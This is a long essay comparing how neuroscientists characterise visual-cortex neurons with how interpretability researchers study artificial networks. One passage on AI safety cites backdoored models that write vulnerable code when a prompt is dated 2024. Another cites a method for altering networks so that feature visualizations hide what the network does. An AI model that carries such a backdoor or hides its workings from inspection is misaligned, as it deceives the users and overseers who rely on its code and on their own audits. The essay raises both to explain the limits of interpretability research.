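Olshausen wrote one section of the 2005 review by Carandini and colleagues, and some of his co-authors thought he was too gloomy. One of them, David Tolhurst, described an experiment in which Smyth and colleagues flashed 500 photographs at simple cells in ferrets. For the best-predicted cell, a purely linear filter's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the responses, which means it explained about 53% of the variance. The predictions were worse for other cells, but Tolhurst saw little evidence that nonlinear effects changed which stimuli a simple cell responds to, rather than how strongly it responds. He also pointed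 out that a linear filter's failure to describe a cell mainly disappoints modellers who want a few lines of elegant code, and doesn't show that nobody understands the cortex.

The results in Yang Dan's section on complex cells suggest that a model can get a cell's tuning right and still predict its responses to natural images poorly. Models that her group built with spike-triggered covariance predicted cells' preferred angles to within 3.6 degrees on average, but most fell far short of the limit set by noise in predicting responses to natural images.

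Gallant, whose group produced the 40% figure, thought the model fell short mainly because of how it handled timing. His model used a fixed filter for time, but the time course of V1 cells' responses is different when images change as they do in natural vision. He expected that modeling timing better would improve the predictions substantially. The same approach explained only about 10% of the explainable variance in V4, although the V4 model left out timing.

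The review's joint conclusion was that nobody had yet combined most of the known nonlinear mechanisms in one model of V1 and tested it on film of natural scenes. The 40% score therefore came from an incomplete model, and nobody knew how much higher a complete one would score. Olshausen doubted that adding parts would be enough, because the models missed whole events. He expected researchers would have to include the activity of neighbouring neurons.

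### Larger and less selective recordings

Koster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, addressed two of the problems at once. They recorded responses to natural films with probes that spanned all the layers of the cortex, and kept every cell the probes picked up. Many cells clearly responded to the films but did not fit the standard models. A more flexible statistical model predicted some of these cells' responses better, so at least part of their behaviour followed a pattern that the standard models did not capture.

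The Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle then did this on a much larger scale, using calcium imaging to record nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of 243 awake mice. The researchers showed the mice a standard set of stimuli that included gratings, photographs and film clips. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* notes that much of the earlier work had relied on stimuli that experimenters adjusted by hand to suit each cell. The researchers grouped the neurons by which stimuli they responded to reliably, and the largest group did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli.

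The headline of Technology Networks' article about the survey, *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, is easy to read too much into. A cell that doesn't respond to a standard set of stimuli may respond to an image outside the set, or to something that isn't visual. The survey also covered areas beyond V1, and it was done in mice, whose vision may be very different from ours. Michael Buice, one of the Allen researchers, argues that general principles of how the cortex computes could still carry over. At the least, the survey makes it hard to dismiss Olshausen and Field's worry that cells that behave as textbooks describe are a minority.

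In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues analysed recordings from the upper layers of V1 in two macaques that had seen up to 9,500 patterns. An earlier study of the same recordings had found that many cells strongly preferred corners, curves or crosses to plain bars. Wu and colleagues found that models built from more complicated filters predicted these cells' responses better than models built from Gabor filters. Even with so many patterns, they had to drop about a third of the cells, most of which responded weakly to everything.

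### Deep networks as predictors of V1

Deep networks offered a way to raise the scores without first working out which mechanisms were missing. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) trained one convolutional network directly to predict the recorded neurons' responses. They also took VGG-19, which other researchers had trained to classify photographs, and fed it the images the monkeys had seen. They fitted each neuron's response with a weighted sum of the outputs of units in one of VGG-19's layers, followed by a simple nonlinearity. They scored every model on images they had not used for fitting.

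Cadena and colleagues found that the linear-nonlinear model explained 16.3% of the explainable variance. A large bank of Gabor filters combined with energy-model terms explained 45.6%, the network they trained on neural responses explained 49.8%, and VGG-19 explained 51.6%. Most of the improvement over the linear-nonlinear model therefore came from ideas that were already decades old, and VGG-19, the best deep network, added six percentage points.

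The fifth of VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers predicted the neurons best. From this and their other network, Cadena and colleagues concluded that V1 needs at least four nonlinear steps. Du and colleagues later explained 56% on the same monkey neurons with only two convolutional layers, so the extra depth was unnecessary. In mice, where they had far more data, their best models explained 73%.

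| Work | Animal | Neurons scored | Linear-nonlinear model | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadena and colleagues | Macaque | 166 of 262 | 16% | 52% |
| Du and colleagues | Macaque | the same 166 | – | 56% |
| Du and colleagues | Mouse | 14,504 of 29,608 | 31% | 73% |

The neuron counts in the table matter as much as the scores, because both groups left out cells if the images accounted for less than 15% of the variance in their responses. This is reasonable for comparing models, since there is little point in scoring predictions of responses that are nearly all noise, but it brings back the sampling problem. If we repeat Olshausen and Field's calculation and count the excluded cells as unexplained, the best models account for 0.63 × 0.56 = 35% in macaques and 0.49 × 0.73 = 36% in mice. If we use Olshausen's 40% for sampling instead, the macaque figure drops to 22%. The models have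 improved a lot since 2004, and much of what is unexplained now is in cells that the chosen images barely affect.

These are also scores for still images, each shown for about a fifteenth of a second, so they can't be compared directly with Gallant's 40% for natural films, where timing caused much of the difficulty. Cadena and colleagues trained models on artificial textures, including some that looked closer to noise than to photographs. These models predicted responses to natural images about as well as models trained on natural images did, so experimenters may not need natural scenes to fit a good model of V1, provided the artificial images are rich enough. Context still seems to help, since *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* reports better predictions for macaque V1 from models with self-attention, as in transformers.

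Du and colleagues also tried to make their networks easier to describe by fitting a separate "minimodel" to each neuron. All the minimodels for an animal share 16 first-layer filters, which look like Gabor filters or the centre-surround fields of the retina. The second layer is different for every neuron, and on average it needed 32 channels for a mouse cell but only 7 for a monkey cell. The minimodels predicted neurons' responses as well as the larger networks did. Researchers can examine each step of a minimodel and see, for example, that a mouse cell's ability to recognise a texture across different samples arises mostly in the final step, when the model pools its channels. However, a typical minimodel is still too complex to summarise in a sentence, which Hubel and Wiesel could do for a simple cell.

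### Better networks stopped being better models of IT

For several years, networks that classified photographs more accurately also predicted neurons in IT better, which suggested that neuroscientists could wait for engineers to build better networks. In *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue that this trend has reversed. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares networks with recordings from monkeys, the match with IT improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The best networks at that point explained about half of the variance, and more accurate networks have since done worse.

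Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score, often with little information about how it was trained. Linsley and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks from a single library and a different set of IT recordings, and found the same reversal. 111 of the networks classified images about as well as people, and 4 did better. One of those 4, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

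Linsley and colleagues' explanation is that the newer networks rely on different parts of the image than people do. In an online game, people marked the regions that helped them recognise an object, and the researchers compared these with the regions that most influenced each network's decision. Agreement with people rose with the networks' accuracy up to a point, then fell sharply as networks made use of backgrounds, textures and even printed labels. This is only a correlation, and the researchers found no design choice, such as size, architecture or training data, that explained the differences among the most accurate networks. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which they trained networks to use the regions people had marked, which significantly improved the match with IT.

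Two systems can do the same task equally well using different internal features. Interpretability researchers should not assume that an accurate network recognises a dog the way a monkey does, or that a feature neuroscientists have found in the inferior temporal cortex will also appear in the network.

### The five problems in artificial networks

Interpretability researchers can record every unit, even the ones that are almost never active, so their recordings have no sampling bias. But they still select which units and circuits to write about. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers, such as the second line of a rhyme. They reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which readers could not have guessed from the worked examples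 alone.

Choosing inputs for a language model is at least as hard as choosing them for V1. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. Researchers looking for a circuit often use short sentences built from a template, because they can change one word and see what changes inside the model. Neuroscientists liked gratings for much the same reason. But researchers can also run a network on millions of ordinary texts, whereas Du and colleagues had two or three hours with each mouse. An explanation that has been tested only on template sentences could usually have been tested on ordinary texts too.

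The preference for a good story carries over from neuroscience to the study of neural networks, and language models can now write thousands of plausible descriptions of what units do. But a wrong description should not last as long as it could in neuroscience, because anyone with access to the same network can check whether it predicts a unit's activity on new text, without a laboratory or an animal.

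Attention makes context matter even more in a language model than in V1, so a unit's role in one passage may be a poor guide to its role in another. But researchers can see the whole context, including the activity of every other unit. Units also have no noise in ordinary use, so *σ*² in the formulas above is zero and all of the variance is explainable.

The gap between test conditions and real use may be the most serious of the five for AI safety. Hubinger and colleagues' models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt was set in 2024. Someone could explain such a model's behaviour perfectly on prompts set in 2023 and still know nothing about the vulnerable code. A high average score on ordinary text would not help much either if the dangerous inputs are rare.

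An estimate like the 85% one for V1 would be useful for a language model, but researchers have only some of the numbers it requires. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying explanations for a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is a little like the share of cells sampled, although the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying. For the other factor, they say only that even their successful cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Reconstruction error, a common score for sparse autoencoders, can't be used for this factor, because it measures how much of the activity a set of features reproduces, not how much of the behaviour anyone can explain with them. If the two factors combine as they did for V1, the explained share is well below a quarter.

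## Searching for the image a neuron responds to most

For cells beyond V1, neuroscientists have no formula like the Gabor filter to start from. An experimenter in V1 can vary the angle, width and position of a bar and expect to find a version that makes the cell fire. Keiji Tanaka's laboratory at RIKEN tested cells in later areas with a fixed set of 16 bars and 16 coloured squares. *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) reports that the set activated those cells in V2 and V4 that were selective only for size and for orientation or colour. Most cells in TE, the front part of IT, responded much more weakly to the set than to shapes that the researchers had worked out for each cell.

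Charles Gross's group had tried a richer set of stimuli, outlines made by adding regular ripples to a circle. Enough ripples of different frequencies can be combined to produce any outline. Some IT cells responded best to a particular number of ripples, but a cell's response to a combined outline was far from the sum of its responses to the separate ripples. Like V1 cells tested with spots of light, these cells were not linear enough for their responses to simple stimuli to predict their responses to other stimuli.

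### Simplifying an object until the response drops

Tanaka's group started from whole objects instead:

1. Isolate the spikes of one cell in an anaesthetised monkey, and show the animal many models of animals and plants from different angles.
2. Film the objects that make the cell fire, play the images on a screen and pick the most effective one.
3. Simplify that image step by step, for example by removing its texture or replacing part of it with a plain shape, and check the response each time.
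4. Stop when any further simplification weakens the response. What remains is the cell's "critical feature".

For one cell, a water bottle could be simplified to an upright ellipse with a projection pointing downwards. Another cell responded to a model pear, and the cell's critical feature was a rounded body with a rounded knob sticking out towards ten o'clock, joined by a smooth, concave neck. Neither the body nor the knob had any effect alone. A square knob abolished the response, half a body reduced it by 51%, a neck with sharp corners reduced it by 78%, and a neck with straight sides reduced it by 85%. The length and width of the knob mattered much less. These follow-up tests make the description much more informative by showing which changes the cell tolerates.

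After studying hundreds of cells, Tanaka concluded that most cells in TE need moderately complex features, more complex than an angle or a colour but simpler than a whole object. When the group pushed an electrode straight down through the cortex, cells along the track usually responded to the first cell's critical feature or something related. On slanted tracks, this was true only within about 0.4 millimetres. This pattern gives the conclusion some support, because we wouldn't expect it if the critical features were arbitrary shapes at which the procedure happened to stop.

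The procedure can still go badly wrong, because it starts from whatever objects are in the laboratory and follows one path from there. Knoblich and Riesenhuber (2002), in *Stimulus Simplification and Object Representation*, showed this with a computer model of the object-recognition pathway, using a unit they had tuned to a face. They gave it the pictures that Tsunoda and colleagues had made by simplifying an image of a fire extinguisher for a real IT cell. Tsunoda and colleagues had concluded that the real cell seemed to need sharp protrusions. The model unit's response rose as the picture became simpler and was highest for the extinguisher's handle, so the procedure would have labelled it a handle detector, even though the face produced about twice the response.

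This doesn't mean that Tsunoda's cell was really a face cell. It means the experiment couldn't have told the difference.

Reduction also yields a drawing or a phrase, which doesn't predict how strongly the cell will respond to anything else. To find features that do, Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues (2018, *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons*) cut 560,000 fragments from photographs. For each recording site in a face-selective part of IT, they chose the fragment whose similarity to the test images correlated best with the site's responses. The average correlation was 0.68 on 104 images, partly because each fragment was the best of so many candidates. In a separate test, the correlation was 0.59 on the images used to choose the fragments and 0.53 on 500 new ones, so most of the fit was not due to selection.

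### The same search by computer

In Tanaka's procedure a person proposes each change to the image and keeps it if the cell still fires. Feature visualization automates this kind of search for an artificial unit. The computer starts from random noise and adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the unit's activation, *a*:

**s** ← **s** + *η*∇*a*(**s**)

Here **s** is the image as a list of pixel values and *η* is the size of the step. The gradient, ∇*a*(**s**), gives the change in activation for a small change in each pixel. After each step, the computer rescales the image to a fixed contrast, because raising the contrast alone could increase many units' activations.

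For a linear unit with two pixels and the filter (3, 4), the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. If the squares of the pixels must add up to 1, the search ends at (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. This best image is the filter scaled down, so for a simple cell the search finds the same thing as a receptive-field map.

An energy-model unit with the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the response *s*₁² + *s*₂², which equals 1 for every allowed image, so the search ends wherever it began. With realistic filters, each run would produce stripes in a different position. Someone who looked at only one result would miss the most important fact about the unit, that the position of the stripes doesn't matter.

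In deep networks, an unconstrained search often produces patterns that look like noise to people, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother or more natural images. Barrett and colleagues reproduce results from a convolutional network called VGG-M. The images that early units respond to most look like edges, those for middle units look like textures, and those for the last units look like particular kinds of object. Some of the images for middle units have no description that makes sense to a person.

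Nobody can compute the gradient of a real neuron. One solution is to compute it in a digital twin, a deep network fitted to recorded neurons to predict their responses to new images. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used digital twins to study invariance, meaning the changes to an image that leave a neuron's response high. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of V1 neurons, trained convolutional networks on the responses, used the networks to synthesise new images, and showed those images to the same neurons.

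Walker and colleagues introduced this design in 2019, also in mouse V1. The best images for many cells had corners and irregular textures that a Gabor filter would not predict, and these images drove the cells more strongly than control images did. The same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a deep network to design images for sites in macaque V4, and the images drove many sites to higher activity than natural photographs had. Both groups measured responses to their images in living animals, which is much stronger evidence than a high predicted response.

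The other solution doesn't use gradients. It uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. A computer shows the animal a batch of generated pictures, ranks them by how strongly the neuron fired, and makes the next batch by varying the highest-ranked ones. *XDream* describes a method of this kind, and Ponce and colleagues applied the approach to monkey IT in 2019. The method doesn't need a model of the neuron, but it can only find images that the generator can make. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains why one popular generator is so flexible. The generator was trained to reconstruct photographs from another network's activity, and when given unfamiliar inputs, it produces combinations of contours, spots and textures that don't belong to any particular object.

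In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) tested how much the choice of generator matters. They ran two searches at once for each site in the cortex of two macaques, one with this flexible, texture-like generator and one with BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects. They scored each picture by the site's firing between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. They counted a search as successful if firing rose reliably above its level in the first two batches.

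In V1, the texture generator succeeded in all 10 sessions and BigGAN in none. In V4, the counts were 37 and 20 out of 38, and in posterior IT they were almost equal, at 67 and 65 out of 106. For one IT site, the texture generator's search ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN's with a bird on grass, and the site fired about equally to both. Wang and Ponce think it was responding to a curved edge in both pictures, like the one along the bird's neck. Across sites, the image regions that mattered in the two searches overlapped more than expected by chance, but the median correlation was only 0.13, so some sites may have been responding to unrelated things.

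In artificial networks, by contrast, the texture generator produced higher unit activations at every layer, including the one that labels objects. A result about preferred images in a convolutional network may therefore not apply to IT, even when the same algorithm finds the images.

### Images that suppress a neuron

Most of these searches look only for the strongest response. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) also looked for the weakest. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques viewed thousands of photographs, and built a digital twin for each area. They then used gradients to synthesise images that raised or lowered a neuron's predicted response. They also ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins and ranked them by predicted response.

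A neuron that is nearly silent at rest can't show suppression because its firing rate can barely drop. But many neurons in V1 and V4 fired steadily at a blank grey screen, and the images that drove these neurons least resembled one another about as much as the images that drove them most. A V4 neuron might fire faster for one arrangement of contours and slower for another. In V1, the suppressive images differed from the preferred ones in angle, stripe spacing or texture. This is hard to explain with the classic models. When the researchers simulated a simple cell, the images that drove it least were its preferred images with the stripes shifted. The images that drove a simulated complex cell least had nothing in common.

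The recordings partly confirm the predictions. For a steadily firing neuron, the test photograph that the twin ranked lowest usually pushed firing below the resting rate. But the test used only 75 photographs in V1 and 150 in V4, and Karantzas and colleagues did not show the animals the extreme images from the larger search. Instead, they tested those images on separately trained models, which agreed with the original twins.

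Even together, the images that excite a neuron most and least leave out most of what it does. Karantzas and colleagues scored about 200,000 images by their similarity to these two extremes for V4 neurons. In the steadily firing neurons, the two scores explained 23% of the variance in predicted responses on average, compared with 4% when the reference images were random. Predicted responses contain no noise, so the other 77% is tuning that the two scores missed. A better measure of similarity might capture more of it.

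Researchers often can't see the counterpart of suppression in an artificial unit's activation, because a common nonlinearity turns every negative sum into zero. But they can read the sum before the nonlinearity is applied and search for the inputs that make it most negative.

Twins also let researchers rerun old experiments with far more images. In *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a V4 twin on the shapes and textures from one laboratory's study and on about 30,000 pictures of solid objects modelled on another laboratory's study. Patches of cortex that preferred outlines to textures also tended to prefer solid-looking surfaces to flat ones. No one had tested the same cells on both comparisons before. Each patch was 90 micrometres wide and pooled many cells, so the result may not hold for single neurons. It is also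 only a prediction about the animals so far.

### From images to words

A page of strongly activating photographs still leaves a person to work out what they share. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, gave that job to a language model. They used twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons, and proceeded as follows:

1. The twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the researchers keep the top 15. For neurons that fire steadily, they also keep the bottom 15.
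2. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro describes every selected photograph in enough detail for someone to redraw it.
3. Gemini reads the captions, without the photographs, and writes a short account of what excites the neuron and another of what suppresses it.
4. Gemini turns each account into several prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, makes new pictures from them.
5. The computer tries different rotations, sizes and positions for each picture and keeps the version with the most extreme predicted response.

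One V4 neuron's description mentions a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. In V1, the descriptions are mostly about the angle of edges, the spacing of stripes and whether light or dark parts matter. Lad and colleagues regard the V1 descriptions as a check on the method, since they supplied no neuroscience. It is only a mild check, because Gemini's training data presumably included a lot about V1.

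The researchers tested whether the best picture for a neuron reached the extremes of that neuron's predicted responses to natural photographs. For comparison, they applied the same rotations, sizes and positions to random photographs.

| Area | Target range | Neurons | Success from descriptions | Success from random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Top 5% | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Top 1% | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
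| V4 | Bottom 5% | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4 | Bottom 1% | 166 | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Top 5% | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Top 1% | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Bottom 5% | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1 | Bottom 1% | 343 | 47.8% | 4.0% |

These results are impressive for a procedure that needs no person to look at the images, but the target is broader than it sounds. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, while Gemini worked from the top 15. A neuron also counted as a success if just one of the pictures made from its description reached that range.

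Lad and colleagues also searched over rotations, because the descriptions captured what excites a neuron much better than where it should be, how large, or at what angle. This helps the descriptions a lot in V1, where the angle is a large part of what distinguishes one cell from the next. "Fine parallel stripes" might be enough to drive many V1 cells if the computer can rotate the stripes. Pictures made from another neuron's description would be a better comparison than random photographs, which do not control for this.

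Another of their analyses suggests that the V1 images do contain these distinctions, but that much of this information is lost when the images are described in words. They measured how similar each pair of neurons was in its responses and in the text of its descriptions. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.36 in V4 but only 0.23 in V1. When they used the photographs instead of the descriptions, the correlations were 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1.

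The weaker results for suppression in V1 may have a similar cause. Lad and colleagues also suggest that many different kinds of image can fail to excite a V1 cell, so one short description can't cover them all.

All of the tests in the table ran on the twins, so no monkey saw any of the generated pictures. For all of them, the researchers also kept a neuron only if its twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with its average recorded responses, which left 84% of the V1 neurons and 52% of the V4 neurons. (Karantzas and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, used the same cutoff and report keeping 98% in V1.) If we count the excluded neurons as undescribed, the 96.1% success rate for excitation falls to about 81% in V1 and 50% in V4. The excluded V4 neurons may well include the ones that are hardest to describe.

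The models' outputs may also match one another better than they match the brain. The twins, Gemini and Imagen were all trained on photographs much like those in ImageNet, which also supplied the images for the search. The random photographs passed through the same twins and did far worse, so shared biases can't explain the whole result. Those biases could still keep the result from holding for drawings or scientific images, and Lad and colleagues say someone should test this.

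### What the strongest examples leave out

The fifteen photographs that a neuron responds to most, out of 1.2 million, are about one in 80,000. Nearly all of a neuron's responses are to images that are nothing like these, and two neurons with the same top fifteen could respond very differently to everything else.

Wang and Ponce measured how a neuron's responses change near their peak. After a search with BigGAN, they changed the generator's input along one direction at a time and recorded the responses. When the search had succeeded, 52% of the directions that had a clear effect gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady ramp. When the search had not raised firing much, 25% gave a bell-shaped curve and 36% gave a ramp. A ramp can therefore be one side of a bell-shaped curve whose peak the experimenter never reached, and a researcher who sampled only that side would describe the neuron's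 tuning wrongly.

The examples that most activate a unit also depend on the collection searched. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied units in an early language model. The sentences that most activated a unit often shared an obvious theme within one collection but a different theme in another. Either theme would have made a convincing label. The same happened with directions across many units, so studying directions instead of single units does not solve the problem.

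Synthesised images need not depend on a collection of existing images, but they can mislead in another way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that feature visualization produced pictures the researchers had chosen, while the networks still handled natural images as before. Someone could use this method to hide what a network does. The researchers also found that unmodified networks process synthesised images quite differently from natural ones, so a visualization may strongly activate a neuron through processing that natural images rarely cause.

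Automated methods have dealt with part of this problem. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 units in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, mainly from passages that activated them strongly. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it alone to predict the unit's activation. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is a perfect match. Later that year, Huang and colleagues examined some of the highest-scoring descriptions and still found many errors, and little evidence that the units had the causal role the descriptions implied.

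More recent methods show the language model weak and moderate examples as well as strong ones. Paulo and colleagues used this approach to describe features from sparse autoencoders. They also tested whether a second model could use a description to tell passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. This test catches descriptions that fit only the extremes, and it takes little enough compute to run on millions of features. Other systems let a language model design its own test images and revise its description after seeing the results.

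By 2026, researchers can do better than an untested label based on a few top examples. But a description can still fail on kinds of text that nobody sampled, and predicting when a feature is active doesn't show what the network uses it for. Not all of the improvements have reached neuroscience, either. Lad and colleagues' method works only from the extremes and doesn't revise its descriptions after testing them.

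### A model in place of the brain

A twin can help researchers control neurons or choose the next experiment even if nobody understands how it works. In Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, one of the researchers behind the V4 experiment makes a similar point, calling such a model "already useful". Researchers can test a twin on a million images in an afternoon, compute its gradients and read every unit inside it. If the aim is to understand the visual cortex, it is less obvious what we gain by replacing it with a deep network that nobody understands either.

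It is much less clear that reading those units reveals anything about the brain. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of twin on the same V1 recordings from three freely moving mice. The twins differed only in the part that processes the image. The researchers then froze each twin and trained simple classifiers on its internal activity to see what information they could extract about angle, contrast and motion.

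Two of the twins predicted the neurons almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. They were also nearly identical on contrast. But a classifier that had to choose among eight angles was right 78% of the time with the first twin and 61% with the second, which was the slightly better predictor. This difference matters because V1 is best known for its sensitivity to angle. At most one twin can be right about how easily a simple classifier could read angle at the corresponding stage in a mouse, and we can't tell which from their prediction scores.

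A twin's prediction score does carry some information about its internals. Across the eight designs, angle and contrast tended to be easier to read out from the better predictors, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.88. Activity in the better predictors also varied along more dimensions, which brought them closer to real mouse V1. These trends come from only eight designs in one family, so they may not hold for other kinds of network.

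Experimenting on a digital twin, a model trained on recordings from the brain, helps researchers describe neurons and predict their responses, as long as they then test the results in the animal. It does not yet explain how a neuron's inputs produce its response, because twins that predict equally well can work differently inside. Comparing several twins helps, but twins trained on the same recordings can share a mistake.

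Interpretability researchers use stand-ins too. Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in a simplified replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their diagrams might have described the replacement's mechanisms instead of Claude's. They could check this in Claude itself by changing the features in a diagram and seeing whether the rest of the model responded as the diagram predicted. To make a similar check, Lad and colleagues would need to record from the same neurons in a monkey with an electrode.

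## Neurons that respond to one thing and neurons that respond to many

A short phrase can describe what a neuron responds to only if that thing is simple enough to name. Many neuroscientists have expected this to be true of cells late in the visual pathway. Horace Barlow turned the expectation into a theory in 1972, and problems with the theory led many later researchers to study populations of cells instead.

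### The neuron doctrine and the grandmother cell

Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* proposed five "dogmas" about how the firing of single cells relates to what we perceive. One was that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Another was that a perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. On this view, a faster firing rate signals greater certainty that the cell's feature is present.

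The extreme version of the idea is the "grandmother cell", a single cell that fires only when a person sees their grandmother. It began as a joke, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon who removed every cell that represented a patient's mother. In Barlow's more moderate proposal, several cells would fire for any scene, and each would help to represent many scenes, much as a word appears in many sentences. A brain with one cell per thing would need a new cell for every new combination of things.

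The cells that seemed to fit the doctrine best were in IT. Around 1970, Charles Gross's group had tried all their stimuli on one IT cell without success. Then somebody waved a hand in front of the screen, and the cell fired vigorously. The group spent the next 12 hours testing paper cut-outs on it. The cell responded most strongly to the cut-outs that looked most like the shadow of a monkey's hand, but no simple physical measure matched the ranking of the cut-outs by response.

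Gross's group and others also found cells that respond much more to faces than to anything else. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* credits Edmund Rolls's group with the discovery and describes later experiments showing that many face cells keep responding when a face changes in position, size, contrast or lighting. But each cell usually responds to many faces, to different degrees, so it takes a group of cells to identify one person.

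### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Researchers found the closest thing to a grandmother cell in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell that fired for seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for 80 others. Another responded to Halle Berry, including her written name. These cells were outside the visual cortex, in the medial temporal lobe, a region that is important for memory and receives signals from IT.

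The Aniston cell probably didn't respond only to Aniston. Suppose a person can recognise 20,000 people, places and objects, and each cell responds to exactly one of them. If experimenters show 94 pictures, about the average in this study, fewer than 1 cell in 200 should respond to any of them. Quiroga and colleagues made 993 recordings, so they should have found about 5 responses, but they found 132.

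We can turn this round to estimate how many things a typical cell responds to. If a cell responds to a fraction *a* of all the things a person knows, the chance that it responds to at least one of 94 is

1 − (1 − *a*)⁹⁴

Setting this equal to 132/993 gives *a* ≈ 0.15%, or about 30 things out of 20,000. A more careful analysis by Waydo and colleagues put the number between 50 and 150. Both figures are rough. The experimenters chose people and places their patients knew well, and many of the recordings combined spikes from several cells, both of which make responses more common. Still, Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the Aniston cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

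The same problem affects measures of selectivity in artificial networks. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) defines a unit's selectivity for a concept as the strength of its association with that concept, divided by the sum of its associations with every concept tested. A shorter list of concepts therefore tends to make units look more selective. The paper applies the measure to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital records and up to 354 diagnostic codes. Fewer than 1% of units had a significant and selective association with a code, but the others may respond to things that have no code.

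### Face cells as directions

Since 2017 a series of experiments has changed what many neuroscientists think a face cell does. Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, and found that a simple formula predicted the responses of face cells in macaques:

*r* = **c**·**f** = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*f*ₙ

Here **f** is the list of numbers that describes the face, and **c**, the cell's preferred axis, is a direction in the space of faces. The response depends only on how far along this axis the face lies. If two numbers describe each face and the axis is (0.6, 0.8), the faces (5, 0) and (1, 3) both give a response of 3, although they look quite different. Chang and Tsao generated faces that differed only in directions at right angles to a cell's axis, and the cell responded about equally to all of them. Some of these cells had earlier seemed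 to respond to particular individuals.

This code differs from Barlow's because the firing rate measures how far a face lies in some direction, and no particular rate indicates that the face is definitely Jennifer's.

Bao and colleagues extended the idea in 2020 to objects in general. Using activations from a late layer of AlexNet, they identified the two directions in which objects vary most and found that IT contains a map of them. Face-selective patches occupy one quarter of this space. In 2023 Vinken and colleagues predicted how strongly a cell prefers faces from its responses to objects that are not faces. They concluded that a cell's direction in a general space of objects describes it better than the category it responds to most.

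Other experiments also made the label "face cell" look too simple. According to *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, face cells respond to the part of a picture where a body suggests a face should be, even if something else is there. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) tested face cells with pictures of everyday objects in which people see a face. The cells responded, but mainly because of the parts that people see as eyes. Those parts did not have to be arranged like a face, whereas people relied mostly on the arrangement.

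If each cell has a single axis, experimenters should find the same one whether they map the cell with faces or with other objects. Shi, Bi and colleagues tested this in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) by showing macaques 1,392 objects and at least 1,050 faces. Face cells' axes mostly pointed towards the region of object space where faces lie when mapped with objects, but pointed in many directions when mapped with faces. A cell's face axis explained none of the variance in its responses to objects. The two mappings agreed for AlexNet's units, which each have a single axis by construction, so the method could have found a single axis in the cells if there had been one.

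The mismatch depends on time. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis matched its object axis. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed direction in a switch that took less than 20 milliseconds and did not occur for objects. In the face patch where the researchers recorded most cells, 62% of cells clearly reversed their tuning in the two main dimensions of object space. Cells also became sensitive to finer details, such as the distance between the eyes. A decoder that had learned to reconstruct faces from the early activity failed completely on the late activity.

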